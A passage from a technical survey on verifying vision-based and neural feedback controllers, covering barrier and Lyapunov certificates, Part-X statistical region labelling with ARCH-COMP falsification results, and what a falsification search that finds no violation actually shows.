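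Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) completed this map in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They also searched each cell for collisions first and re-checked any they found with higher-precision arithmetic. For the remaining cells, they followed the reachable set forwards for part of the run, then worked backwards from a collision to show that no state in that set could lead to one.

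| Analysis | Unsafe cells | Safe cells | Unknown cells | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, grey images | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, grey images | 3,464 | 6,536 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour images | 3,498 | 4,677 | 1,825 | 550 |

On the grey images, the simulations by Cai and colleagues had missed only one unsafe cell. Of the 6,537 cells in which they saw no collision, 6,536 were safe. Proving this for the cells that had been unknown took about 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours. Akinwande and colleagues don't guarantee that their bounds account for all rounding errors. On the colour images, they had so far analysed only three of the 1,825 unknown cells.

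For the colour images, they replaced the generator with a model whose only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof then covers a range of conditions that an engineer can understand, whereas the latent variables of an ordinary generator have no clear meaning. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the latent variables altogether, because they greatly enlarge the set of images and loosen the bounds. On four benchmarks, this made the robustness bounds 1.9 to 69 times narrower. But the proof covers only one image for each state, so it doesn't account for changes in the light.

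Neither approach guarantees that the model's images match a real camera's. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their model only on images from a driving simulator.

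## Using simulations to propose a safety certificate

Most of the proofs so far follow the closed loop one step at a time, so their errors build up and they often cover only a limited period. Engineers can also prove safety with a certificate, a function of the state whose properties rule out failure at any time. They use simulations to find a candidate function, then use a solver to check it for all states at once.

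### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a smooth function B that assigns a number to every state. If the closed loop changes the state at the rate f(x), then B changes along a trajectory at the rate

Ḃ(x) = ∂B/∂x₁ · f₁(x) + … + ∂B/∂xₙ · fₙ(x)

This rate depends only on the current state, so computing it takes no simulation. B must satisfy three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
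2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. Ḃ(x) < 0 for every state with B(x) = 0.

Suppose a trajectory from a starting state reached an unsafe state. B would begin at or below zero and end above it, so there would be a last moment when B equals zero. After that moment, B would stay positive. But by condition 3, B is falling at that moment, so it must be negative just afterwards, a contradiction. The argument has no time limit, so the system is safe forever. The region where B ≤ 0 is therefore an invariant, like the one in the VerSAILLE proofs.

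For example, suppose x changes at the rate −x, starts between −1 and 1, and is unsafe at a distance of 2 or more from zero. The function B = x² − 2 is at most −1 on the starting states and at least 2 on the unsafe ones. B changes at the rate −2x², which equals −4 wherever B = 0.

Condition 3 must be a strict inequality. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, require only Ḃ ≤ 0, which is not enough in general. For example, suppose x rises at the constant rate 1, the starting states are x ≤ −1 and the unsafe states are x ≥ 1. If B = x³, then B = 0 only at x = 0, where Ḃ = 3x² = 0. All the conditions hold with the weaker inequality, yet every trajectory reaches an unsafe state.

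### Fitting a barrier to simulations

*Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues, 2018) presents a barrier for a car that follows a straight path at constant speed. A neural network steers the car using its distance d from the path and its heading error θ. The car starts at most 1 unit from the path and at most 11.25 degrees off course. It must never be more than 5 units away or point almost 90 degrees off course.

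They look for a quadratic function W that is positive and falls along every trajectory, then set B = W − ℓ for some constant ℓ. The boundary B = 0 is then an ellipse. The procedure is as follows:

1. Simulate the closed loop from random states.
2. Fit W to the simulated states by linear programming.
3. Ask the solver dReal for a state, outside the starting set but not yet unsafe, where W falls more slowly than 10⁻⁶ or rises.
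4. If dReal returns one, simulate from it, add the new states to the data and go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise, choose ℓ so that the ellipse contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones.
6. Ask dReal whether any starting state lies outside the ellipse or any unsafe state inside it. If so, try another ℓ.

Linear programming works in step 2 because the unknown coefficients enter the conditions linearly. Let W = ad² + bdθ + cθ². Suppose a simulation passes through d = 2 and θ = 0.1, where d is changing at the rate 0.1 and θ at the rate −0.5. W then changes at the rate 0.4a − 0.99b − 0.1c, which must be negative. Each simulated state adds another such inequality.

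Tuncali and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 1,000 neurons. These are some of their results, averaged over 30 runs with different initial simulations:

| Neurons | Candidates for W | Time per dReal query (s) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 55 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 35 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 379.8 | 746 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 379.4 | 643 |
| 700 | 1.0 | 19.1 | 76 |
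| 1,000 | 1.0 | 50.4 | 153 |

The simulations were good enough that the first or second candidate usually passed. Each linear program took about 2 s or less, so the solver's queries took up most of the time in the longest runs. Runs were slow at 300 and 500 neurons but faster for larger networks, so the slow runs do not mark a size limit. Tuncali and colleagues attribute them to the rules of thumb dReal uses to choose its next step. They tested no network larger than 1,000 neurons, and the car has only two state variables, so the experiment does not show how well the method works on more complex plants.

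Errors in the simulations cannot produce a false proof, because dReal checks the candidate for W against its own version of the equations. Matlab, which ran the simulations, may compute the network's activation functions slightly differently from dReal, which could lead to a worse candidate. The proof does assume that the real controller uses the same weights and functions as dReal's version.

### The two answers from dReal

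dReal is an SMT solver (short for satisfiability modulo theories), a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. To check a certificate, an engineer asks it for a state that breaks one of the conditions.

No algorithm can answer every such question exactly if the formulas may contain sines. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, therefore define a relaxed problem with a small tolerance δ, which an algorithm can always solve when the variables have bounded ranges. dReal gives one of two answers:

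- "Unsat" means that no solution exists. For a certificate, this proves that no state breaks the condition.
- "δ-sat" means that a solution exists if every equation may be off by up to δ. The original formula may have no solution.

For example, x² + 0.0005 = 0 has no solution. With δ = 0.001, dReal may still return "δ-sat", because the left side is within 0.001 of zero at x = 0. With δ = 0.0001, it must return "unsat".

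The solver discards parts of a box that cannot contain a solution. Gao and colleagues give the example of x = y², with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. If y were between 2 and 4, y² would be at least 4, but x is at most 2. The solver can therefore cut the range of y to [0, 2]. When it can't cut any further, it splits the box and continues with the pieces. If it discards everything, it returns "unsat". If a piece smaller than a preset width survives, it returns "δ-sat".

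A "δ-sat" answer about a certificate can therefore mean that a condition fails or holds by a margin too small for the tolerance. The engineer can evaluate the condition at the returned state or repeat the query with a smaller δ. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal also produces logical proofs of its answers, which a separate theorem prover can check.

### Training the certificate and the controller

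A quadratic function may be too simple to separate the starting states from the unsafe ones, so Peruffo and colleagues use a neural network for B. They train it on sampled states, use an SMT solver to search for violations, add any they find to the samples, and train again. This loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS).

Condition 3 is hard to train because it applies only where B is exactly zero, and random samples almost never land there. Peruffo and colleagues instead use samples where B is close to zero. When they penalised violations among these samples, training reduced the penalty by reshaping B until no samples were close to zero. They solved this by rewarding samples near zero where B falls. Their method was up to 100 times faster than earlier ones, but the loop may never find a certificate.

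In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) train the controller and the barrier together on a similar car. They do this without simulating trajectories, because the three conditions involve only single states and their rates of change.

### Cheap searches during training

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train a controller together with a Lyapunov function V, which proves that the system also settles at a target state. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and each control step must reduce it by at least a fixed fraction κ:

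V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x)

With κ = 0.1, V falls to about 0.5% of its initial value in 50 steps.

The certified region contains the states in a chosen box with V(x) < ρ. For every state in the box, the verifier must show either that V(x) ≥ ρ, or that V falls fast enough and the next state is still in the box. A trajectory that starts in the certified region then never leaves it, because V stays below ρ and the state stays in the box. V − ρ therefore serves as B. If the region contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the controller is safe.

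Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, but certified only the region enclosed by a level curve of V that fits inside the box. Yang and colleagues show the difference with a system that multiplies a two-dimensional state by 0.9 at every step. With V = x₁² + x₂² on a square box, the earlier methods certify the largest circle inside the square, which covers 79% of its area, while the new condition certifies the whole square.

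The training alternates between two steps:

1. Draw many random states from the box and move each one in the direction that most increases the violation of the conditions, without leaving the box. This is called projected gradient descent.
2. Add the resulting violations to the training data and adjust the controller and V to remove them.

This search is a falsifier, but it looks for states that break the certificate's conditions instead of trajectories that end in failure. It needs only one control step and runs on a graphics processor. Earlier CEGIS methods often called a slow solver in every round of training. Yang and colleagues run their verifier, α,β-CROWN, only after training, trying several values of ρ to find the largest region it can verify.

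The gain was clearest on larger systems. For a cart that balances a pole, their verifier took 129 s instead of 448 s on networks trained by an earlier method. They were also the first to certify neural controllers that measure only part of the state, including one for a simplified quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane and has a six-ray distance sensor. The quadrotor system was the largest they verified, with eight variables including the errors in the estimated state, and its final verification took 8.9 hours.

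While comparing methods, Yang and colleagues found that the earlier program had skipped parts of the box for one aircraft model. When they corrected this, its training no longer succeeded. Errors in the program that checks a certificate can therefore make the certificate unreliable.

### Making the certificate easier to verify

A controller can pass every gradient search for violations and still take hours to verify. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, explain that training on counterexamples removes violations at single states but does not tighten the verifier's bounds between them. They therefore divide the box into smaller boxes, compute the verifier's upper bound on the violation in each, and train the networks to reduce it. They keep splitting the boxes where the bound is still positive, and the verifier later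 starts from the resulting division.

The table compares the results. The last column gives the certified region's share of the box, calculated from the volumes that Shi and colleagues report.

| System | Variables | Time, Yang and colleagues | Time, Shi and colleagues | Growth of certified region | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 times | 88% |
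| Car following a path, large steering range | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 1.1 times | 58% |
| Quadrotor, full state | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 16 times | 1% |
| Quadrotor, distance sensor | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 164 times | 0.1% |

The times leave out training, which took 2 hours for the last system. Even after growing 164 times, its certified region covers only about a thousandth of the box. The certificate proves nothing about the rest, which may contain many safe states. The verifier still has to divide the state space, and examined 2.7 billion boxes for this certificate. Without the division from training, it did not finish within 12 hours.

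Training on counterexamples also needs a good starting point, because if the first controller is poor, new violations appear faster than training removes them. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), Li, Zhong and colleagues therefore first produce a nearly working controller. They simulate trajectories from the current estimate of the certified region and enlarge the training box to include every state visited by the trajectories that converge. A second stage then removes the remaining violations. On continuous-time systems, the certified regions were 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods. Their extended version of α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal.

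*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that itself searches for counterexamples before attempting a proof, much like the earlier procedure for cells. It uses gradient search as the falsifier, then computes quick bounds over the whole box before any splitting. Engineers with dReal scripts can switch to this verifier by changing one line.

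In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes the certificate, and an SMT solver or the proof checker Lean checks it.

### When simulator queries are enough

For monotone systems, simulations can provide both a candidate certificate and its proof. A system is monotone if raising any of its state variables never lowers any of them later. In many traffic models, for example, adding cars to one road never leads to fewer cars on another. If "unsafe" means too many cars and a simulation from the fullest starting state stays safe, then every emptier starting state also stays safe for as long as that simulation runs.

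In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) extend this to unlimited time by training a barrier that is itself monotone. Checks on a cell's boundary, which need only simulator queries, then establish the conditions for the whole cell. Under mild assumptions about how the cells divide the state space, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of state variables. They certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659.

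These proofs require engineers to know that the system is monotone, and many controlled vehicles are not. The path-following car, for example, is not monotone because it must steer further right as it drifts further left. Alavi and colleagues note that engineers can embed any system in a larger monotone one, although the resulting enclosures can be loose.

### What a rejected certificate means

If the solver rejects a certificate, the controller may still be safe, because a certificate of a different shape may work. Suppose x changes at the rate −x + 4y and y at the rate −y, both start between −1 and 1, and a state is unsafe if x is 5 or more from zero. The solver would reject every circle x² + y² = ℓ as a barrier, because x² + y² rises at the rate 4x² wherever x = y. The ellipse x² + 16y² = 17 works, because it contains all the starting states, x stays within 4.13 of zero on it, and every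 trajectory that meets it crosses inwards.

In the method by Tuncali and colleagues, dReal finds states where W does not fall fast enough. These violations are not failures of the controller either, since the car may never reach those states. The query also excludes the starting states, so a simulation that fails from a violating state would not refute the safety claim. The procedure ends without a conclusion if the linear program has no solution or the limit on attempts is reached.

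Only a counterexample shows that the controller is unsafe. It also shows that no barrier exists for that initial set, so here too it makes sense to run an ordinary falsifier first.

### One certified region or a map of cells

A map gives a separate answer for each cell, so it is useful even when some of the proofs fail. A barrier for the whole initial set is impossible if even one starting state fails. In that case, the engineer can look for a barrier around a smaller set, as Yang and colleagues do by adjusting ρ.

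Safety proofs can also cover different periods. The eight-cell map of the one-neuron controller proved 62.5% of the initial set safe, but only for two steps. Negative states double at every step, so they all eventually reach the unsafe level of −0.9. The state −0.125, for example, becomes −1 after three steps. The function B = −x certifies the states from 0 to 0.5, or 50% of the initial set, as safe for all time.

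Engineers can combine the two methods. If a reachability tool shows that all trajectories from a cell enter a certified region without first becoming unsafe, it can stop there and label the cell safe for all time. Stopping early leaves less time for errors to build up.

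## Maps labelled by statistics instead of proof

On most of the maps so far, a cell is labelled safe only after a proof. Some systems exist only as black-box simulators, which return a trajectory for each input but provide no equations for a verification tool to analyse. Engineers can still use simulations to estimate which regions contain failures and how large the failing regions are. The resulting map also has safe, unsafe and unknown cells, but its labels can be wrong.

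### How Part-X labels a region

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm of the same name, now part of the Ψ-TaLiRo toolkit. The algorithm fits a separate Gaussian process to the robustness in each region, which handles jumps in robustness better than a single model would. Each process predicts the robustness ŷ(x) at every state x in its region, with a standard deviation s(x) that is zero at simulated states and grows with distance from them.

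Part-X starts with the whole search space as one undecided region and repeats these steps:

1. Cut each undecided region in half along a randomly chosen dimension.
2. Simulate a minimum number of evenly spread states in each new region. Then add simulations one at a time where the model expects the largest improvement on the lowest robustness so far.
3. Fit the Gaussian process to the region's simulations.
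4. Draw R batches of M random test states and evaluate the model at each. This needs no new simulations.
5. Label the region satisfying, violating or undecided.
6. Spend some further simulations on the labelled regions, mainly where the model predicts the highest chance of a violation. Withdraw any label that the new data no longer support.

The algorithm stops when it runs out of simulations or when every region has a label or has reached the minimum size.

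For the label, Part-X estimates a low quantile of the region's smallest robustness and a high quantile of its largest. If x_rm is test state m in batch r, these are

L = (1/R) Σᵣ minₘ [ŷ(x_rm) − 1.96 s(x_rm)]

U = (1/R) Σᵣ maxₘ [ŷ(x_rm) + 1.96 s(x_rm)]

Let V_L and V_U be the variances of these two averages. The rule is then

- satisfying if L − 1.96 V_L > 0
- violating if U + 1.96 V_U < 0
- undecided otherwise

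For example, suppose the lowest prediction in a region is 0.5 in every batch, the standard deviation at that state is 0.2, and no other state in the region has a smaller lower bound. Then L = 0.5 − 0.39 = 0.11, and the region is labelled satisfying. If the standard deviation were 0.3, L would be −0.09 and the region would stay undecided.

The rule is less cautious than it looks. If the model is right, the factor 1.96 gives about 95% confidence at a single state, but not across all states in the region at once. The printed rule also multiplies this factor by the variance V_L, while the usual margin for an average uses the square root of the variance. If V_L is 0.0001, the rule subtracts about 0.0002 instead of 0.02.

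Part-X also estimates the failing share of the search space. *ARCH-COMP 2022* (Ernst and colleagues, 2022) defines this share as the fraction of the volume where a chosen quantile of the model's prediction is below zero. A state can therefore count as failing even if it was never simulated.

### A two-dimensional example

Pedrielli and colleagues test the algorithm on functions with known formulas. One is Himmelblau's function,

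f(x, y) = (x² + y − 11)² + (x + y² − 7)² − 40

with x and y between −5 and 5. It plays the role of the robustness, so a point fails if f is zero or less. The failing points form three separate patches.

Since the formula is known, one can work out which labels would be correct after each round. Suppose the cuts alternate between the two dimensions:

- After two rounds there are four squares with sides of 5. Each contains a point where f = −40 and others where f is positive, so all four should stay undecided.
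- After four rounds there are 16 squares with sides of 2.5. Four of them contain no failing point. In the square where x and y both run from −2.5 to 0, for example, the lowest value is about 23.
- After six rounds there are 64 squares with sides of 1.25. Only one fails everywhere, with x from 2.5 to 3.75 and y from 1.25 to 2.5. At its top right corner, f is only −0.06, so the model has to be very accurate to label it violating.

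Part-X sometimes labels a region too early. In a run that Pedrielli and colleagues plot, two regions labelled violating in the seventh round also contained satisfying points, and in the eighth round there were violating points in space labelled satisfying. *Inside the Box* (Khandait, 2022) shows a run on the same function in which Part-X withdrew a label after more simulations.

Part-X still estimated the failing area accurately. With 5,000 evaluations per run, its estimate averaged 17.65 out of 100 over 50 runs. Pedrielli and colleagues compare this with 17.03 from random sampling, but integrating the formula numerically gives about 17.7, which is closer to the Part-X estimate. The boxes give a much rougher estimate, as those labelled violating or undecided covered 25 to 32 on average, depending on the number of test states.

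These functions are smooth and have only two inputs, which suits a Gaussian process.

### The F-16 experiment

Pedrielli and colleagues also applied Part-X to a simulated F-16 fighter with a system that pulls it up before it hits the ground. The controller is hand-written, and the model has 16 continuous variables. The search varies only the starting roll (36 to 51 degrees), pitch (−90 to −97 degrees, nose almost straight down) and yaw (45 to 67.5 degrees). The altitude must stay above zero for 15 seconds.

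They ran Part-X 50 times from each starting altitude, with 5,000 simulations per run, and compared it with the same number of uniform random simulations:

| Starting altitude (ft) | Part-X runs with a violation | Random runs with a violation | Part-X's failing share, per million | 95% bounds, per million | Random sampling's failing share, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 687 | 671 to 702 | 679 |
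| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 4.9 | 0 to 12 | 2.3 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | 4.2 | 0 to 10.3 | 0.8 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 to 9.3 | 0 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 to 8.8 | 0 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

At 2,338.4 ft, 250,000 random simulations missed a failure that Part-X found in four runs, so Part-X was better at finding failures near the limit. At 2,300 ft, its estimate agreed with the one from random sampling.

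The estimate for 2,338.5 ft is more doubtful. The largest loss of altitude in any experiment was about 2,338.46 ft. If the loss hardly depends on the starting altitude, as the results suggest, an aircraft that starts at 2,338.5 ft just clears the ground. Part-X still estimates that about three starting states in a million fail. Pedrielli and colleagues call an estimate inconclusive if its interval includes zero, and leave the engineer to decide whether to accept the risk or run more simulations.

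The bounds come from the variation between runs. They match the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the 50 estimates, cut off at zero. An error that affects every run the same way does not widen them. The model's own uncertainty had no visible effect either, since using its median or its 99% quantile gave the same printed results.

### Labels from conformal regression

Fan, Qin, Xia, Zutshi and Deshmukh label regions with conformal regression, which does not require the model to be right. As Pedrielli and colleagues describe it, their method bounds the highest and lowest robustness in a region, then keeps the region as safe, rules it out or splits it. In its simplest form, conformal regression works as follows:

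1. Fit any model to some of the region's simulations.
2. Run n further simulations and record how far each result is from the model's prediction.
3. Sort these errors and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it d.

For a new random state, the true robustness is then within d of the prediction with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 further simulations and α = 0.05, d is the 95th smallest error. If d is 0.3 and the lowest prediction in the region is 0.5, the method can label the region safe, because 0.5 − 0.3 is positive.

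A poor model makes d larger, so fewer regions get a label, but the guarantee still holds. It requires the new state to come from the same probability distribution as the n further simulations. If those simulations started from states drawn uniformly over the region but a car usually starts in one corner, the guarantee does not apply to the car. A falsifier's samples can't serve as the n simulations either, because it selects them to find failures.

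The guarantee also permits a patch of failures that fills 1% of a region when a random state there is 95% certain to be safe. Reducing α to one in a million would take at least 999,999 further simulations in that region, since the position (n + 1)(1 − α) cannot exceed n.

Pedrielli and colleagues object that the method performs differently depending on the sampling distribution, which the user must supply, and that it doesn't estimate the robustness at a single state. Part-X provides both, but its labels depend on the Gaussian process being accurate.

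### Zero failures estimated after finding failures

The ARCH competition's falsification category has published results for Part-X since 2022. Part-X had ten runs of up to 2,000 simulations for each requirement. Khandait and colleagues list its 95% bounds in the 2026 report but do not analyse them in depth. These bounds match those in the 2022 report and in Khandait's thesis, although the thesis gives different settings for how many simulations each region receives.

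The results for uniform random search provide a check on the bounds. If it found ten violations in 741 simulations, roughly 1.3% of the inputs fail. The last column below gives such estimates, counting 1,500 simulations for each trial that found no violation. They assume that random search and Part-X used the same input formats.

CCx requires the gaps between five cars in a row to stay above 7.5. AT52 requires a gearbox to stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Neither system has a neural controller. NN and NNx are the requirements on the levitating magnet. "Free" means that participants chose the input format, and "fixed" means that the competition chose it.

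| Requirement | Part-X runs with a violation | Part-X's 95% bounds on the failing share | Failing share from random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT52, fixed | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 1.3% |
| CCx, free | 9 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 0.10% |
| CCx, fixed | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 0.07% |
| NN, free | 10 of 10 | 48.4% to 88.0% | 2.6% |
| NN, fixed | 10 of 10 | 0 to 13.6% | 0.36% |
| NNx, fixed | 10 of 10 | 0 to 1.2% | 0.12% |

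In the first three rows, Part-X found violations in simulation but still reported that none of the search space fails. The organisers' program confirmed all 29 violations.

The same table contains values as small as 0.000027, so rounding does not explain the zero bounds. If the competition's bounds also measure the variation between runs, both are zero whenever all ten runs estimate zero. That still leaves unexplained how a run can find a violation and estimate zero.

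One possible reason is that the failing region is too small for any random test state to land in it. That could happen with the steam condenser, but it doesn't explain AT52. If 1.3% of the inputs fail, about 130 of 10,000 uniformly sampled test states should fail too, so the Gaussian process must have predicted that nearly all of them were safe.

The model can make this mistake because it treats an isolated violation as a narrow dip. Suppose the average robustness is 0.5 and one simulation gives −0.1. With no other simulations nearby, the prediction at another state is 0.5 − 0.6c, where c is its correlation with the violating one. The prediction is negative only if c exceeds 5/6. Part-X uses the correlation

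c = exp(−Σ θₗ (xₗ − x′ₗ)²)

where x and x′ are the two states and θₗ controls how quickly the correlation falls along dimension l. Suppose there are ten dimensions, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and every θₗ is 5. The dip is then a ball with a radius of 0.19, which fills less than a millionth of the space. There is only about a 0.2% chance that any of 10,000 test states lands in it.

More cuts would help, but Part-X had too few simulations for them. Each region needs at least 20 simulations, so 2,000 simulations support at most 100 regions. Halving the range of each of AT52's ten input values once would produce 1,024 regions, and doing the same for CCx's 20 input values would produce more than a million. AT52 is also a poor fit for a Gaussian process because its robustness stays flat and then jumps.

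The free-format NN result has the opposite error. If at least 48% of the inputs failed, about two random simulations should find a violation, but even Part-X needed 15.2 on average. A likely reason is that the estimate can count uncertain states as failing. For example, if the predicted robustness is 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the 5% quantile is −0.11, although the predicted chance of a violation is only 12%. The bounds for the fixed-format NN and NNx contain the random-search estimates, but they are wide.

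Part-X found no violation for the steam condenser. Its bounds are 0 to 0 in the free input format and 0 to 0.0027% in the fixed one. The condenser does have violations, so the free-format bounds are wrong if that format can produce them. Khandait points out that the fixed-format result indicates possible failures even though the search found none.

#### The competition's F-16 results

On the competition's F-16 benchmark, Part-X found no violation and both its bounds are zero. The 2026 report lists four other entries that each found a violation in all ten trials, after 46 to 389 simulations on average. *ARCH-COMP 2023* (Menghi and colleagues, 2023) already listed two tools that had found violations, one in all ten trials and the other in seven of ten. Khandait's uniform random search found none in ten runs of 2,000 simulations.

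These results may not all describe the same problem. The competition's pitch and yaw ranges differ from those in the experiment by Pedrielli and colleagues. The 2026 report also does not give the starting altitude, and in Pedrielli's experiment a 100 ft change in starting altitude was enough to go from hundreds of failures per million to none. The organisers' program cannot yet check F-16 results. The F-16 results are therefore weaker evidence against Part-X than the AT52 results, where the program confirmed the violations.

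### What the guarantee assumes

Pedrielli and colleagues prove bounds on how much of the space Part-X mislabels. They assume that

- the search space is closed and bounded, and the robustness is bounded on it,
- the space divides into regions in which the robustness is smooth,
- the Gaussian process passes a cross-validation check on the initial simulations, and
- the settings of the Gaussian process, including the θₗ, are known.

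Part-X estimates these settings from the simulations, so the last assumption does not hold exactly. When there are many dimensions and few simulations, the estimates can be far off.

The proof starts from a bound for a single region. With probability at least 1 − α, the mislabelled fraction of a region with n simulations is at most

[ln(1/P) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1] / n

where P is a probability that the model assigns. For n = 20 and α = 0.05, this is at least 0.50 even if P = 1, so up to half of the region could have the wrong label. For n = 1,000 it can be as low as 0.018. Bounds of this type also normally require independent random samples, whereas Part-X chooses many of its samples to find low robustness.

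To cover several regions, the proof multiplies together one minus the bound for each. With ten regions of 20 simulations each, the resulting probability is at most 0.1%, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing at the competition's budget.

Pedrielli and colleagues claim the smallest error only as the number of simulations approaches infinity, and that error depends on the minimum region size. The competition results are consistent with this claim because they come from relatively few simulations. Khandait also notes that some of the zero estimates become positive at a higher confidence level. However, an engineer with 2,000 simulations cannot rely on "0 to 0 at 95% confidence" as a description of the system.

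### Using the map to direct proofs

The journal version, *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues, 2023), recommends using the estimated probability of undiscovered failures to decide when to stop testing. The AT52 result is a reason not to rely on that estimate alone.

The map is more reliable for deciding where to work next. Pedrielli and colleagues suggest concentrating further simulations and debugging on the regions most likely to fail, and Khandait suggests searching those regions exhaustively. Part-X can also label regions using another falsifier's simulations, without running any of its own. This shows an engineer which parts of the search space those simulations left undecided.

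If the equations of motion are available, the labels can also save proof effort:

| Part-X label | Next step | If the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying, with a large margin | Attempt a proof on the whole region | The proof fails, and the engineer splits the region |
| Satisfying, with a small margin | Split the region first, or use a tighter analysis | The extra splits cost time |
| Violating | Confirm a counterexample with a validated simulation | No simulation confirms a violation, and the region goes to the proof tool |
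| Undecided | Search briefly, then split | The engineer splits a region that a single proof could have covered |

A wrong label only wastes time, as with the hints that a falsifier gives a proof tool. A region that Part-X labels satisfying stays unknown on the engineer's own map until a proof succeeds, and one labelled violating stays unknown until someone confirms a counterexample, because that label may come from the model's predictions alone.

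## What is shown when no violation is found

Suppose a falsifier has used up its budget without finding a violation. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. The search was thorough.
2. A thorough search would probably have found a failure if there were one.
3. This search found none.
4. Therefore, the controller is safe.

Pedrielli and colleagues say it is still an open question what engineers can conclude from a search that finds no violation. Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) reports that practitioners ask what assurance they get from a fuzzing campaign that exposes no bugs, and when it is safe to stop.

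The fourth statement doesn't follow from the first three, even if they are all true. At most, they support the conclusion that the controller is probably safe, and how likely that is depends on the first two.

### Was the search thorough?

A falsifier can only find failures that its input format can express, so running many simulations does not make a search thorough. The format can decide the result, as it did for random search on one of the gearbox requirements. On the same requirement, Part-X found no violation in ten runs of up to 2,000 simulations each when participants chose the format. Khandait and colleagues report that Part-X found a violation in every run with the competition's fixed format, after 13.3 simulations on average.

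The search method matters too, even when every tool uses the same format. These are the 2026 results for the simulated car whose speed must stay below 120, with the fixed format:

| Method | Trials with a violation | Mean simulations when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0 of 10 | – |
| ARIsTEO | 0 of 10 | – |
| ATheNA | 0 of 10 | – |
| ConBO-LS | 5 of 10 | 1,131.7 |
| ForeSee | 8 of 10 | 472.6 |
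| CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | 10 of 10 | 30.7 |
| GLLMPro (language model) | 10 of 10 | 1 |

The first three methods had a combined budget of 45,000 simulations and found nothing. GLLMPro's first input was a counterexample in every trial.

Any falsifier can miss a violation that exists. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) compared four falsifiers on systems with AI controllers, and each found no violation on at least one benchmark where another found one.

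### Would the search have found a failure?

Let p again be the probability, before the search, that the controller is unsafe, and d the probability that the search finds a violation if there is one. A search can come up clean because the controller is unsafe and the search missed the failure, which has probability p(1 − d), or because the controller is safe, which has probability 1 − p. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the controller is unsafe after a clean search is

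p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.9, this is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. The search has reduced the probability from one in two to one in eleven. Other values give very different results:

| | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| p = 0.5 | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| p = 0.9 | 82% | 47% | 8.3% |

#### Where d comes from

The main objection to this calculation is that engineers usually estimate d from known failures. This leaves out failures that every search misses, so the estimate tends to be too high.

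Ten random searches found no violation of the simulated car's speed requirement, although the car can violate it. The competition has nine other requirements for the same car model, and with the fixed format, random search found violations of all nine in every trial, 90 out of 90. An engineer might therefore set d to 0.99. With p = 0.5, the engineer would then calculate that the probability of a speed violation was 1% after one clean search and about 10⁻²⁰ after ten, if the searches were treated as independent evidence.

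Repeated runs of the same search are not independent evidence of safety, because they all have the same weakness. Suppose that 10% of unsafe controllers have only failures that the search can never find, and that each run detects any other unsafe controller with probability 0.9. If the controller had a 50% chance of being unsafe before the search, that chance falls to 16% after one clean run and 9.1% after ten. More runs would leave it at about 9.1%, but a different kind of search could reduce it further.

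Repairs cause a similar problem. If engineers fix every failure that a falsifier finds and then run the same falsifier again, the remaining failures are mostly ones it is bad at finding. The value of d from the first round is then too high for the second.

A completed proof gives a better estimate of d, the chance that a search finds a failure if one exists, because it also reveals the failures that the search missed. In the emergency braking map with grey images, simulation missed only one of the 3,464 unsafe cells, so d was 99.97% per cell. For the ACAS Xu collisions at equal altitude, 1,500 random simulations have a d of only about 2%, so a clean search would lower p, the probability that a failure exists, from 50% to 49.6%. An estimate of d from one system may therefore be useless for another.

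#### Where p comes from

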